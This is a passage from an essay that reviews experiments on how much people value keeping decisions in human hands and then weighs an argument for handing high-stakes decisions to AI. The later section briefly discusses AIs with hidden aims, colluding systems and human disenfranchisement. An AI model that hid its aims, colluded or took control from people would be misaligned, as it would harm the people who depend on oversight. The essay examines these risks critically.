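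I would not put much weight on this yet, because only nine teams had conflict and the researchers did not assign teams to disagree. Some people may be stubborn, and so both quarrel with their partners and refuse to delegate. Members of the nine teams were also more likely to confirm a proposal without discussing it first, so their choices may have been less careful. If a team set its minimum carelessly, the gap between its two lotteries would be a poor measure of how much it valued control.

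The results are also hard to explain by self-reliance. People who share a decision carry out less of their own, which could explain why the premium was low in the teams that agreed easily. But members who felt excluded or gave up presumably carried out even less, and their teams had the highest premium. Perhaps people who have just had to fight for a say in a decision are reluctant to give it away.

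Even in the harmonious teams, the Cologne students were deciding about their own earnings. A council member who votes on an asteroid mission also represents people outside the room, and might value the council's role because those people expect to have a representative, a reason the students did not have.

### Being heard when it is too late

People can care about having a say without having any power to decide. In 1990 Lind, Kanfer and Earley published an experiment on this with 179 undergraduates. The experimenter set a goal for how much of a task the students should complete. Some students could give their opinion beforehand, some only afterwards, and some not at all.

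Students who spoke before the goal was set rated the procedure as fairest. Those who spoke afterwards, when they could no longer affect the goal, still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke. Feeling that they had some control explained only part of the benefit of speaking.

This is evidence that people care about being heard as well as about getting their way. It also fits Scanlon's symbolic reason for wanting a choice, since asking for someone's opinion treats them as a person whose opinion is worth hearing.

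An instrumentalist can reply that people may value being heard because it suggests they will get better outcomes later. A student might reasonably expect an experimenter who listens to be kinder for the rest of the session, and a citizen might expect a government that listens to choose better next time. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask people how they expected to be treated later. The students also gave up nothing by rating a procedure as fair, so their ratings don't show that they would have given up money, let alone safety, to be heard.

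Hearings on asteroid defence could take place years before a mission, when they might still change the plan. A hearing held after a machine had deflected the asteroid might make people feel better about the deflection, but it would give them no control over what had happened. The students' reaction is not entirely reassuring, because a government could use such hearings to make people content with having no influence.

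### Citizens and foreigners in Switzerland

Laboratory experiments can't show much about having a permanent share in governing a country, but Switzerland offers a natural comparison because its regions, called cantons, differ in how easily citizens can call a referendum or propose a law. Frey and Stutzer (2000), in *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, found that people reported being happier in cantons with more direct democracy. They explained that voters may get policies closer to what they want, and may also value taking part, whatever the policies are.

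Frey and Stutzer tested whether direct democracy makes people happier only through its policies by comparing citizens with foreigners in the same Swiss cantons. Foreigners live under the same policies but generally can't vote in the referendums, so if only the policies mattered, both groups should benefit about equally. From a survey of more than 6,000 residents, Frey and Stutzer estimated that the benefit was about three times as large for citizens, and they attributed the difference to the right to take part. Their later paper, *Beyond Outcomes* (2005), adds that having the right raised well-being but using it did not.

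That last result matters for collective risks, since people could not vote on every missile alert. If people mainly value having the right to decide, they might keep most of the benefit under a system that usually acts alone but that they could overrule or abolish by a vote.

The main weakness of the comparison is that it assumes citizens and foreigners get equally good outcomes, although citizens vote for policies that suit citizens. Some Swiss towns used to hold votes on whether individual foreigners could become Swiss, and a foreigner who lost such a vote had reason to be less pleased with direct democracy. The gap between the groups could therefore come partly from differences in outcomes. Cantons also differ in language and culture, which may affect the two groups differently.

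Even if the right to vote caused the whole gap, the gap would be in how satisfied people feel, which is itself an outcome.

### From small sums to survival

In the Zurich experiment, a successful project paid a principal at most 560 points, or about 34 francs. Payments were twice as high in half of the games, and the premium was roughly twice as high in those games too. Bartling and colleagues conclude that the value of a decision right could be substantial when the stakes are very large.

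The premium people place on deciding can't keep growing in proportion to the stakes. Suppose an asteroid would kill everyone on Earth, and a machine has a 99% chance of making it miss. If a person's premium stayed at 16.7% of the value at stake, that person would be equally happy with a human council that had only an 85% chance, since 85 plus 16.7% of 85 is about 99. Choosing the council would mean more than a billion extra expected deaths, which hardly anyone would accept. These experiments don't show where the premium stops being proportional between 34 francs and the end of the world.

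The two cases also differ in who stands to lose. A principal in Zurich who kept a decision right gave up mostly their own money. Someone who chooses the less reliable council also puts everyone else at risk, and may feel they have no right to do that for the sake of something they value. But everyone else may value it too.

People may also value deciding less when the choice is a terrible one. Bartling and colleagues found that the premium people place on deciding was smaller when the principal's and agent's interests conflicted more, and they suggest that people dislike making decisions that go against someone else's interests. If so, the premium should be higher for asteroid defence than for a nuclear launch, at least when the deflection endangers nobody. More than a quarter of Freundt and colleagues' participants would pay to avoid choosing even between two harmless lotteries. Many more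 might want somebody else to choose when cities are at stake.

The most important difference may be that nearly all of these participants had complete control over their decision, while a citizen has only a tiny share in a collective one. Researchers could study this by giving groups of 2, 20 and 200 people a shared prize and asking each person how much of it they would give up to have the group vote rather than have an outsider decide equally well. If the amount fell towards zero as the groups grew, people would seem to value their own influence, and would probably care little about a vote among eight billion. If people in the largest groups would give up as much as those in the smallest, they would seem to value the group's control over its own fate, and might do so even when the group is everyone on Earth.

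## Experiments on accepting decisions by machines

In the economists' experiments, people who paid to keep a decision right were mostly keeping it from another person. Other researchers have studied how people react when a machine would decide instead. They usually describe a hypothetical surgery, trial or drone strike and ask participants who should decide. These scenarios can involve life and death rather than a few francs, but participants lose nothing if they answer carelessly.

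For such a study to show that people care about process, the human and the machine must have the same chances of success, and participants must believe that they do. Few of the studies meet the first condition, and none fully checks the second.

### An early finding of aversion

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, reported nine studies of Americans and Canadians. In one, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed for life. An operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. Participants rated how acceptable it was for the doctor or the computer to make the decision, on a scale from 1 to 5. Other studies used the same scale for different decisions:

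| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Operation after which Jason dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Operation after which Jason recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

A good outcome made both the human and the machine more acceptable as decision-makers, but the machine remained much less acceptable than the human. Bigman and Gray conclude that people are averse to machines making moral decisions even when the results are good.

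These studies kept the outcome participants read about the same, but not the chances of reaching it. A participant might think HealthComp just got lucky with Jason, as the launch machine with the loose wire did, so the studies don't rule out a simple fear that machines choose badly.

Participants also rated how well each decider could think and feel. They gave machines low scores for thinking and extremely low scores for feeling, and these scores statistically accounted for much of the gap in acceptability. People who doubt that a machine can think are probably worried about outcomes, because they expect mistakes, while those who mind that it can't feel may hold something like Susienka's view that a decider must bear the moral weight of the decision. When Jason recovered, only the scores for thinking clearly helped to explain the gap. In another study, HealthComp spoke in an emotional voice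 and described itself as having feelings, but this didn't make it significantly more acceptable.

Bigman and Gray's last study came closest to testing whether people prefer a human decision-maker when outcomes are equal. Some participants read that the doctor and HealthComp both had a 75% success rate, and only about 7% chose HealthComp. Others read that HealthComp succeeded 95% of the time and the doctor 75%, and about 72% chose HealthComp.

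The 7% shows which way people leaned, but not how strongly. Participants had to pick one decider, so even a very slight preference for the doctor, or a very slight doubt about the machine's success rate, was enough to make someone pick the doctor. The people who stuck with the doctor at a 75% success rate against the machine's 95% are more striking. If they believed the figures, they accepted 20 percentage points of extra risk to a child, ten times what Ana would accept to have a council deflect an asteroid. But they may not have believed them, and the comprehension questions in these studies tested only whether participants remembered what they had read.

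In a further version, each participant read about only one decider. Raising the success rate from 75% to 95% made no significant difference. An average doctor scored slightly higher than an excellent machine, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People seem to have largely ignored success rates unless they had to choose between two of them. Aversion to machines would not explain why a higher success rate didn't significantly help the doctor either.

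When Bigman and Gray let 100 people choose who should decide about Jason, four chose HealthComp, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor with advice from HealthComp. So far more people wanted the machine to advise than to decide. Again, this preference may be about outcomes rather than process, since people could reasonably expect a doctor with good advice to do better than either alone.

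### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

Later researchers told participants more about the machine's performance and asked what they already believed about it. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka did both for autonomous weapons in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023). Earlier polls had suggested that opposition to these weapons was largely a matter of principle. In an Ipsos poll cited in the paper, 66% of opponents said that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line, while 42% worried about malfunctions.

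In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations operation against insurgents in Nigeria. A commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village. He can use a drone whose human pilot chooses the target from a distance, or an autonomous one whose program chooses it. Participants said which drone he should use. Different groups read different things about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents:

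| What participants read about the risk | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| It is the same for both drones | about 13% |
| It is slightly lower for the autonomous drone | about 61% |
| It is much lower for the autonomous drone | about 66% |

The 7% is the published figure, and the others follow from the published odds ratios. The rise from 61% to 66% could be due to chance.

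Most people preferred the human pilot when told that the risks were equal, but almost half of all participants switched to the machine when it had a slight advantage. Those people may have cared that a human chose the target, but not enough to accept even a modest extra risk to civilians. They resemble Ana, who prefers the council until it becomes noticeably less reliable. Few or none of the rest switched when the machine had a large advantage, which suggests that about a third of participants either objected on principle or didn't believe what they read. Some people may also have switched because the risk to civilians was the only difference the survey gave numbers for, so they thought they were supposed to judge by it.

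Rosendorf and colleagues asked another 300 Americans to estimate the risk without being told it. On average, they put the chance of hitting the wrong target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. The 7% figure therefore does not come from a test with equal outcomes, because people were comparing a drone they thought fairly dangerous with one they thought more dangerous. The British public made a similar assumption about nuclear weapons in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment.

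In this survey, even people who thought the two risks were about equal tended to prefer the human pilot. This is better evidence about process than the answers of people who were told the risks were equal, because it relies on what participants believed, as the quiz experiment on control premiums did. But they may have expected the outcomes to differ in other ways. In another survey, of 1,037 people, those who thought the autonomous drone was more likely to complete its mission were also more likely to prefer it.

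Disliking machines might also partly cause people's beliefs about risk. Hüholt and Szech (2026) found higher rates of delegation to AI for a moral decision, and shifting responsibility seems to have been one of the motives. People seem to have adjusted their beliefs about how capable the AI was in order to justify handing over the decision. People who want a human to decide could presumably adjust their beliefs in the opposite direction. So even a strong link between fear of errors and opposition to machines doesn't show that the fear came first.

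### Whether people share the philosophers' objections

Rosendorf and colleagues also tested two philosophical objections to autonomous weapons. To test Sparrow's objection about responsibility, they had one group read that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. That group was not significantly more willing to use the autonomous drone than people who read only that the risks were equal.

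In the survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by the autonomous drone, and 55% thought the same about moral responsibility. But people who thought so were no more likely than others to prefer the piloted drone. When participants in the group that read nothing about risk explained their choice in their own words, only eight of 216 mentioned responsibility.

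The evidence on human dignity is more mixed. A month after the main experiment, 836 of the participants answered three questions about dignity, including whether even terrorists should be treated with dignity and whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans. People who scored higher were somewhat more likely to prefer the human pilot. This link was not statistically significant in the groups that read that the autonomous drone was safer, or when the researchers weighted the sample to match the American population. The measure is also a little circular, because agreeing that only humans should be allowed to kill humans comes close to stating the preference that the measure is supposed to explain.

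In the larger survey, 71% saw no difference between the drones in terms of human dignity. Leveringhaus similarly argues that an autonomous weapon is no worse in this respect than a mortar. Yet 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to do it, and this group was more likely to prefer the pilot. One participant wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". There seems to be an objection of principle, but most people don't express it in terms of dignity.

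### Jobs that stay off limits

In 2025, Simon Friis and James Riley tried to separate objections about AI's performance from objections of principle across the whole labour market. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes their survey of 2,357 American adults, who rated a sample of jobs from a list of 940. Respondents judged whether AI should do each job, first with its current abilities and then if it could do the job better and more cheaply than humans. They also answered questions designed to measure moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for something is wrong whatever its benefits.

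The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with the imagined AI. People were willing to hand over some jobs, such as cashier and conveyor operator, before AI could do them well. They were unwilling to automate the work of clergy, childcare workers and therapists even when AI was better and cheaper. Friis and Riley also identify jobs where AI is capable but people find its use repugnant, such as school psychologist and fraud examiner.

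People objected mainly to AI replacing workers, not to AI helping them. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports 94% to 96% support for AI as a tool that assists human workers.

This survey asked about AI at its current ability and then about AI that was better and cheaper than humans, with no case in which outcomes were equal. It therefore can't identify people who prefer humans only when everything else is the same. But it is well suited to finding people who still object when the machine is clearly better, provided they can really imagine such a machine.

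It is hard to say what it would mean for an AI to be better at the jobs that stayed off limits, such as looking after a toddler. If part of what a childcare worker provides is affection from another person, an AI that kept children safer and taught them more might still leave them without something they need. Parents who refused the AI would then be worried about an outcome. The same goes for a priest or a therapist. This problem hardly arises for asteroids, because deflecting one doesn't require a personal relationship.

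Not every refusal was probably one of principle. The public still withheld support for automating 42% of occupations, but Friis and Riley describe only a small subset as truly off limits. For the rest, people may have worried about workers losing their jobs or doubted that an AI could do the work. According to the abstract reprinted in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), participants gave 23,570 ratings, only about 25 per occupation, so the overall percentages are more reliable than the result for any one occupation.

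*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most participants didn't oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they wouldn't change their minds even if it proved beneficial. However, people may be poor judges of what would change their minds. Many of those who told Ipsos that autonomous weapons cross a moral line might have chosen the autonomous drone if they had read that it killed fewer civilians. Nobody has asked the same people both questions, so it is hard to tell how many of the opponents who say they wouldn't change their minds actually wouldn't.

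### What the machine is asked to do

In early 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people, split equally between the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries. Participants rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three of the uses were lethal and three were not, and within each group the AI had more or less control. These are the average ratings in four of the countries:

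| Use of AI | Germany | France | UK | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.33 | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.19 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.10 | 5.08 | 4.94 | 5.10 |
| Controlling drones that jam enemy communications | 4.91 | 5.06 | 4.71 | 5.14 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.92 | 5.03 | 4.67 | 5.04 |
| Suggesting ways to attack during combat | 4.80 | 4.93 | 4.45 | 4.93 |
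| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.15 | 4.42 | 3.89 | 4.65 |

People in all nine countries liked the last use least, but only the UK's average rating for it fell below 4, the middle of the scale.

The same people strongly agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, which seems to rule out the autonomous system. Average agreement was above 6 out of 7 in each of the four countries in the table. Many people must therefore have agreed with the principle and still given the system a middling or favourable rating. They may have pictured it destroying drones or missiles rather than soldiers. Or they may accept the principle until they meet a case where breaking it would protect them, as many Americans seem to do with the rule against nuclear strikes on civilians.

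Agreement with this principle and two similar ones predicted lower ratings for the autonomous lethal system, but the belief that AI benefits society predicted higher ratings about four times as strongly. Across all six uses combined, agreement with the principles was almost unrelated to support. People who thought AI was risky were slightly more favourable to military AI, possibly because they feared that other countries would use it against them.

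Jungherr and colleagues didn't tell participants how well the systems worked, so the survey doesn't hold outcomes equal. People who think AI is beneficial may expect it to make fewer mistakes. The survey also can't isolate the effect of human control, because the task changes along with the amount of control. Destroying enemy units is more serious than suggesting how to attack them, whether a person or a machine does it. To isolate the effect of control, researchers would have to describe the same defence system, with the same error rate, once with a human who approves each shot and once without.

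*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) suggests that people are more willing to let a machine check whether others follow moral rules than to let it make moral decisions. In one of its experiments, with 302 participants, the average preference for AI was about 47 for checking compliance and 34 for making moral decisions. When explaining their answers, 35% of those who considered compliance mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those who considered moral decisions. The lack of ulterior motives is at least partly a reason to expect better outcomes from the machine, since a human inspector might go easy on a friend or take a bribe. If the result carries over to collective risks, people might be more willing to let a machine enforce an agreed rule on deflecting asteroids than to let it choose which country should bear the risk.

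People may also care about which verdict the machine reaches. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI and a human disagreed about whether an action was good or bad. Participants showed no general preference for either. They leaned towards the AI when it approved of the action and the human didn't, but did not lean towards the human when the positions were reversed. So participants might show more aversion in a study only of machines that condemn, punish or kill than in a study of machines that rescue people.

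### A test for people who never accept

*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026), an experiment registered in May 2026, comes closer than any of these to measuring how much safety people would give up to keep a human in charge. Chan and Kurtis plan to survey 1,500 American adults about replacing human decisions with AI, either in weapons systems or in courts. Half of the participants will be asked about an AI that acts alone, and the other half about one where a human authorises each decision or can override it.

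Participants first choose between the existing human system and an AI described as producing the same outcomes. They then see the AI improve by 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and anyone who still refuses sees improvements of up to 100%. They do this separately for performance, equal treatment and cost. The smallest improvement at which someone accepts the AI is their switching point. Chan and Kurtis call someone who refuses at every level a never-switcher.

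They planned to collect the answers in the second half of May 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. The possible results would mean different things:

- If most people accept the AI when outcomes are equal, they place little value on having a human decide, at least in these cases.
- If most refuse at first but accept an improvement of 1% or 5%, they may value a human decision mainly as a tie-breaker, or have small doubts about the AI that a small improvement makes up for.
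- If most switch only at 30% or more, they either value a human decision highly or believe only a fraction of the improvement the survey describes.
- If many never switch, they may treat a human decision as a requirement that no benefit can outweigh, which would make them quite unlike Ana. They may also believe none of the figures.

Comparing the two kinds of AI would help explain these answers. If people refuse the AI that acts alone but accept the one with a human in charge, they probably object to a machine having the final say. If they refuse both equally, they may dislike AI in general.

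The registration describes the opening choice as one with "no stated outcome differences", but participants may still assume a difference. In the drone experiment, people who read nothing about the risks assumed that the autonomous drone was much more dangerous. Unless Chan and Kurtis tell participants that the two systems perform equally well, some refusals in the opening choice will reflect only fear of errors.

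A second difficulty is that the human system is always the existing one, and people often prefer to keep what they have. The researchers could check for this by telling some participants that the AI has been doing the job for years and asking them whether humans should replace it. This setup would also be closer to the asteroid case, where the automatic system already runs the telescopes.

Experiments could also test participants' beliefs by letting them bet on whether the AI or the human would do better in the next hundred cases. Someone who bets on the AI but still wants the human to decide can't be basing that preference on doubts about the AI's performance. The bets would have to concern real cases, such as past bail decisions, because a bet on an imaginary war can't be settled.

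To see whether people will act on their opposition, Chan and Kurtis have set aside $100 for an organisation that campaigns against AI in weapons or in courts. Participants can let a computer choose at random what happens to the donation, or decide for themselves whether to cancel it, halve it, leave it alone, raise it by half or double it. The researchers will carry out one randomly selected participant's choice and pay that person a bonus of 75 cents for leaving the donation alone, 50 cents for changing it by $50, or nothing for cancelling or doubling it. A participant who doubles the donation therefore gives up a possible 75-cent bonus to oppose AI.

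Chan and Kurtis take the random option as a sign of indifference, because its average bonus of 35 cents equals the average across the five choices. But a participant who cared only about the bonus could decide personally, leave the donation alone and earn 75 cents. Many indifferent participants may do this, unless they learn about the bonuses only later. A donation also doesn't show why someone opposes AI, since a person who expects autonomous weapons to kill more civilians has as much reason to give as a person who objects to them on principle.

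### How much resistance better performance removes

Three of the studies allow a rough estimate of how much resistance disappears when the machine is clearly better:

| Study | Resistance at first | Resistance when the machine is better | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, surgery | 93% of people, at equal success rates | 28% | 70% |
| Rosendorf and colleagues, drone strike | 87% of people, at equal risk | 34% | 61% |
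| Friis and Riley, jobs | 70% of occupations, with current AI | 42% | 40% |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the last row counts occupations rather than people and its baseline is AI as it was in 2025 rather than equal performance. The surgery and drone studies also took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when most participants had little experience of capable AI. Still, in each study better performance removed much of the resistance, though some remained for a substantial minority of people or occupations.

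The share removed can include people who value human decisions for their own sake, so it should not be read as the share who care only about outcomes. Ana, for example, values the council's role for its own sake but accepts the machine once it is more than two percentage points better than the council. In the surgery and drone studies, most of the people who switched had presumably preferred the human when the two were equally good. If they believed the figures, they put some value on a human decision but would give it up to save enough lives.

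The people who still resist also include some who didn't believe the machine was better and some who worried about other outcomes, such as hacking or unemployment. Their share is therefore probably closer to an upper limit on the share who would refuse a better machine purely because it is a machine.

That limit applies to a child's operation, a drone strike and ordinary jobs. None of these studies asked people about a machine that protects everyone at once. The asteroid system kills nobody when it works and replaces no priest or therapist, so it lacks two of the features that made people resist machines. A machine that orders a nuclear launch is much more like the autonomous drone, and people might demand a larger improvement before accepting it, or refuse it.

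## Whether to hand such decisions to AI

Many people in these experiments gave up a human surgeon or drone pilot once they read that a machine would do better. Bentham's Bulldog thinks humanity should eventually hand most of its high-stakes decisions to AI too. Their June 2026 essay is about machines far more capable than the automatic asteroid system. They want these AIs to reflect on moral questions and change their values in response to good arguments, because AIs that kept today's human values forever would also keep today's moral mistakes.

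### The argument for handing over

Bentham's Bulldog expects AI to outdo people in virtue, judgement and speed. People have each virtue only to a limited degree, because evolution didn't select for goodness, while developers can aim for compassion and honesty directly. A superintelligent AI would also be better at judging hard factual questions, such as how to contain a dangerous new technology, and could keep up if rapid technological change brought one difficult decision after another. Bentham's Bulldog says Anthropic's model Claude isn't coherent enough to be president, but suspects they would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents if it were.

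Better decisions might not justify a handover if people lost something important by it. Bentham's Bulldog replies that taking part in decisions plausibly matters only for its results, in which case people lose nothing as long as the AIs decide better. Even if participation does matter for its own sake, Bentham's Bulldog thinks it matters much less than what is at stake.

They would hand over most decisions only to AIs that met these conditions:

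- There is strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, either from how they behave when they could misbehave or from studying their inner workings.
- They are good at moral philosophy and want to find the truth.
- They don't want to fix any values permanently without a very strong reason.
- Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions they would make, and vastly more intelligent than people before they make most of them.
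- They have already done well when less was at stake, for instance in running a company.

Humans would also make high-stakes decisions in consultation with AI for a time. So the essay does not support connecting today's models to nuclear weapons. But Bentham's Bulldog allows a handover before anyone is sure the AIs have the right aims, if the alternative is worse. This exception could be dangerous, since a government in an arms race can easily persuade itself that every alternative is worse.

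### Whether AI would decide better

Even if developers build a virtuous AI, somebody may change it later. A reader commenting on the website of Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, points out that companies and governments can completely rewrite an AI, which nobody can yet do to a person. Bentham's Bulldog replies that an AI a company controls presumably wouldn't be virtuous, so nobody should hand decisions to it. But the reader fears that an owner could build a virtuous AI, wait for the world to hand decisions to it, and then rewrite it.

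The essay suggests that governments could build the AI together, or require the leading companies' AIs to agree on a plan while investigators check for collusion. Agreement is reassuring only if the AIs make independent mistakes. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) warns of a "monoculture of advice", in which many people rely on similar systems and so make similar choices. It cites research showing that this can leave society worse off even when the system makes each decision-maker more accurate. For example, if ten observatories each had an independent 90% chance of noticing a dangerous asteroid, the chance of all ten missing it would be one in ten billion. If they all switched to the same program, with a 95% chance of noticing it, the chance of a miss would be one in 20.

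Greater intelligence may not bring better judgement either. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) rejects the idea that whoever sees more governs better, which it traces to Plato's philosopher-kings. An AI may detect more errors than people do, but that doesn't by itself give it the standing to decide which ones matter. A machine might correctly calculate that pushing an asteroid east has an 8% chance of dropping it on another country, but the calculation doesn't settle whether that risk is acceptable.

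Bentham's Bulldog would say that a good enough philosopher could answer this question too if it has a right answer, and that the AI should look for a compromise if it doesn't. Suppose that after careful reflection half of humanity would accept one moral theory, 30% another and 20% a third. The AI would then decide like a parliament with seats in those proportions. But nobody would actually reflect or vote, so this compromise faces the same objection as a machine that acts on a predicted referendum.

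It is also hard to tell whether an AI is good at moral philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether it is better than the best humans, but philosophers disagree about the answers. Another reader asked an AI to criticise the essay, and the AI called this problem fatal because checking its answers would require already knowing the right ones. On a Forethought podcast, the host Fin Moorhouse doubted that AIs could evaluate their own philosophy well enough. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, the computer engineer Wei Dai discusses a related worry that AI's wisdom may lag dangerously behind its ability in mathematics, science and coding.

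A machine that predicts asteroid paths is easier to test than one that decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. Astronomers can compare its predictions with the actual paths of thousands of harmless asteroids. For a launch system, engineers can simulate false alarms, but they have no record of real nuclear attacks to test the system against.

*How long is the long reflection?* (Torges 2026) distinguishes learning facts, which AI can greatly speed up, from changing what people value, which Torges thinks happens at a human pace. An AI could compare a thousand deflection plans overnight, while countries might need years to accept a rule about who should bear the risk. If a threat would leave only minutes to respond, people can agree on the rule beforehand and let a machine apply it. Speed is therefore a reason to let machines carry out decisions, but a weaker reason to let them choose the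 aims. The reason to let them choose the aims becomes stronger if, as Bentham's Bulldog expects, AI itself produces a stream of new dangers that nobody could have made rules for.

### What people would lose

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't try to settle whether participation has only instrumental value. They point out that voters already leave most decisions to elected representatives and that few people object to denying children the vote. But neither comparison supports permanently excluding everybody, because voters can dismiss representatives and children get the vote when they grow up.

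*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises Bales's distinction between three ways in which AI could disempower people. It could dominate them by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by making it harder for them to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the main part in deciding humanity's future. A handover that went well wouldn't incapacitate anyone, since people would get more of what they want, but it would still disenfranchise them.

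How much people would lose by handing such decisions to AI depends on how much power they had before. One of the readers argues that most people already have almost no political power, and might live more freely under a benevolent emperor than they do now. The point about power is plausible for nuclear weapons. If a machine replaces a president who can launch alone, a farmer on another continent has no less say than before, but the president's own citizens lose the chance to elect someone more cautious.

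Bentham's Bulldog also argues that the demand for an equal say counts against human control. They expect nearly all future sentient beings to be digital, and cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans. If such minds have interests, letting only humans decide would exclude almost everyone, while giving digital minds equal votes would in effect hand them control. Someone who thinks that all those affected deserve a vote could reply that it is uncertain whether digital minds would have interests at all. The reader worried about owners could add that the powerful might create huge numbers of digital minds that all voted their way. The argument also doesn't apply to a launch computer that has no interests.

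The same numbers support the claim that the stakes matter more than human participation. Bentham's Bulldog thinks handing decisions to AIs could benefit billions of beings for every human it disenfranchised, mostly through better use of distant parts of the universe. For people who care more about what happens nearby, Bentham's Bulldog offers a compromise in which humans keep full control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while AIs decide what to do with the rest.

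Asteroids and nuclear missiles are in the solar system, so under this compromise humans would presumably keep deciding about both. Bentham's Bulldog might want an exception, because a nuclear war that ended civilisation could also prevent everything the AIs hoped to do elsewhere. But then people would lose control over some of the nearby decisions that matter most to them.

### What human control might cost

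Suppose human control over some threat carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, machine control carries a 1 in 2,000 chance, and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is 8 million if humans are in control and 4 million if the machine is. People who are indifferent between the two would accept an extra 4 million expected deaths to keep human control.

Each person's extra risk of dying is 1 in 2,000. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, that is about half of an American's chance of dying in a car accident over a decade, a risk most Americans accept for the convenience of driving. But nobody can opt out of this risk the way a driver can by staying at home.

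The extra risk from keeping humans in control also depends on how long the arrangement lasts. If the chances apply to every year rather than to a single decision, the risk over a century is about 9.5% with humans in control and 4.9% with the machine, a difference of roughly 370 million expected deaths if the population stays the same. Someone might accept the extra risk once, to have a human decide about a particular asteroid, and still refuse to accept it every year.

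People could give human control no weight, a fixed weight, a weight that grows with the number of people excluded from the decision if a machine makes it, or a weight that nothing can outweigh. The table shows the largest increase in the risk of catastrophe that people with each view would accept to keep human control, assuming that the people in danger are also the ones excluded. The weights are only examples.

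| Weight on human control | Threat to a city of 1 million | Threat to all 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| Fixed at 1,000 lives | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8 million |
| 1/2,000 of a life for each person excluded | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Absolute bar on machine control | Any | Any |

In the example with 4 million expected deaths, the first two views favour the machine, the growing weight makes the options equal, and the absolute bar requires human control.

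Ben gives human control no weight, so he would choose the machine even if it were safer by only one chance in a billion. Ana gives it a fixed weight, which counts for little when the threat is large. Choosing a very large weight wouldn't solve this, because if human control were always worth 4 million lives, she would let an asteroid destroy a city of a million people rather than allow a machine to save it.

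A weight that grows with the number of people excluded avoids that result, because each excluded person has the same claim to a say whether the threat is to a city or to the whole world. But it supports less human control than it first appears to, because a president who decides alone excludes almost as many people as a machine does. It favours a vote over either of them and gives little reason to prefer the president to the machine.

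It also helps answer part of the essay's argument about stakes. The example of taking away one person's vote to save a continent shows that one vote has limited weight. But a handover takes away everyone's vote, and the total loss could be large. Still, if a handover saved one extra life for each person it excluded, the benefit would be 2,000 times the loss in the example. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether its estimates of the benefits are right.

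An absolute bar on handing such decisions to AI is hardest to defend when human control would probably lead to extinction. Its supporters could allow exceptions above some threshold, say when a machine would reduce the risk by at least ten percentage points. They would then need to explain why a reduction of nine points isn't enough.

### Decisions that must never pass to a machine

Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, comes close to ruling out handing some decisions to AI under any circumstances. The Pope was speaking on 30 October to participants in a dialogue between the Vatican and AI scientists. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, he said that people must never delegate certain decisions, and that any decision about someone's life or liberty, or about using force,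 must stay under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight".

The Italian text uses *controllo*, which can mean either control or checking. The difference matters because an officer who monitors a launch machine and can stop it has oversight, even though the machine makes the decision.

Leo's May encyclical is stricter. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes him as writing that people can't delegate lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops quotes a passage against entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". Leo's reason is that moral judgement can't be reduced to calculation, because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. According to ACU's *Pope Leo warns of AI’s risks to humanity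 in his first encyclical*, he also holds that moral responsibility can't pass to machines, however sophisticated they become. If he is right, greater accuracy would never be enough to justify handing such decisions to a machine.

These statements clearly rule out a machine that can order a nuclear launch. They may allow one that can only block a launch, since blocking a launch kills nobody and humans could change the machine's instructions and try again. The asteroid case is harder because a successful deflection isn't lethal, but it is irreversible and affects human lives. Read strictly, the encyclical would forbid an automatic deflection even if a comet arrived too fast for anyone to approve one, although letting the comet hit would be irreversible too. Leo's reason suggests a narrower ban, since pushing a rock into empty space involves no other person whom the machine could fail to recognise.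 His reason would apply if the deflection moved the danger from one country to another.

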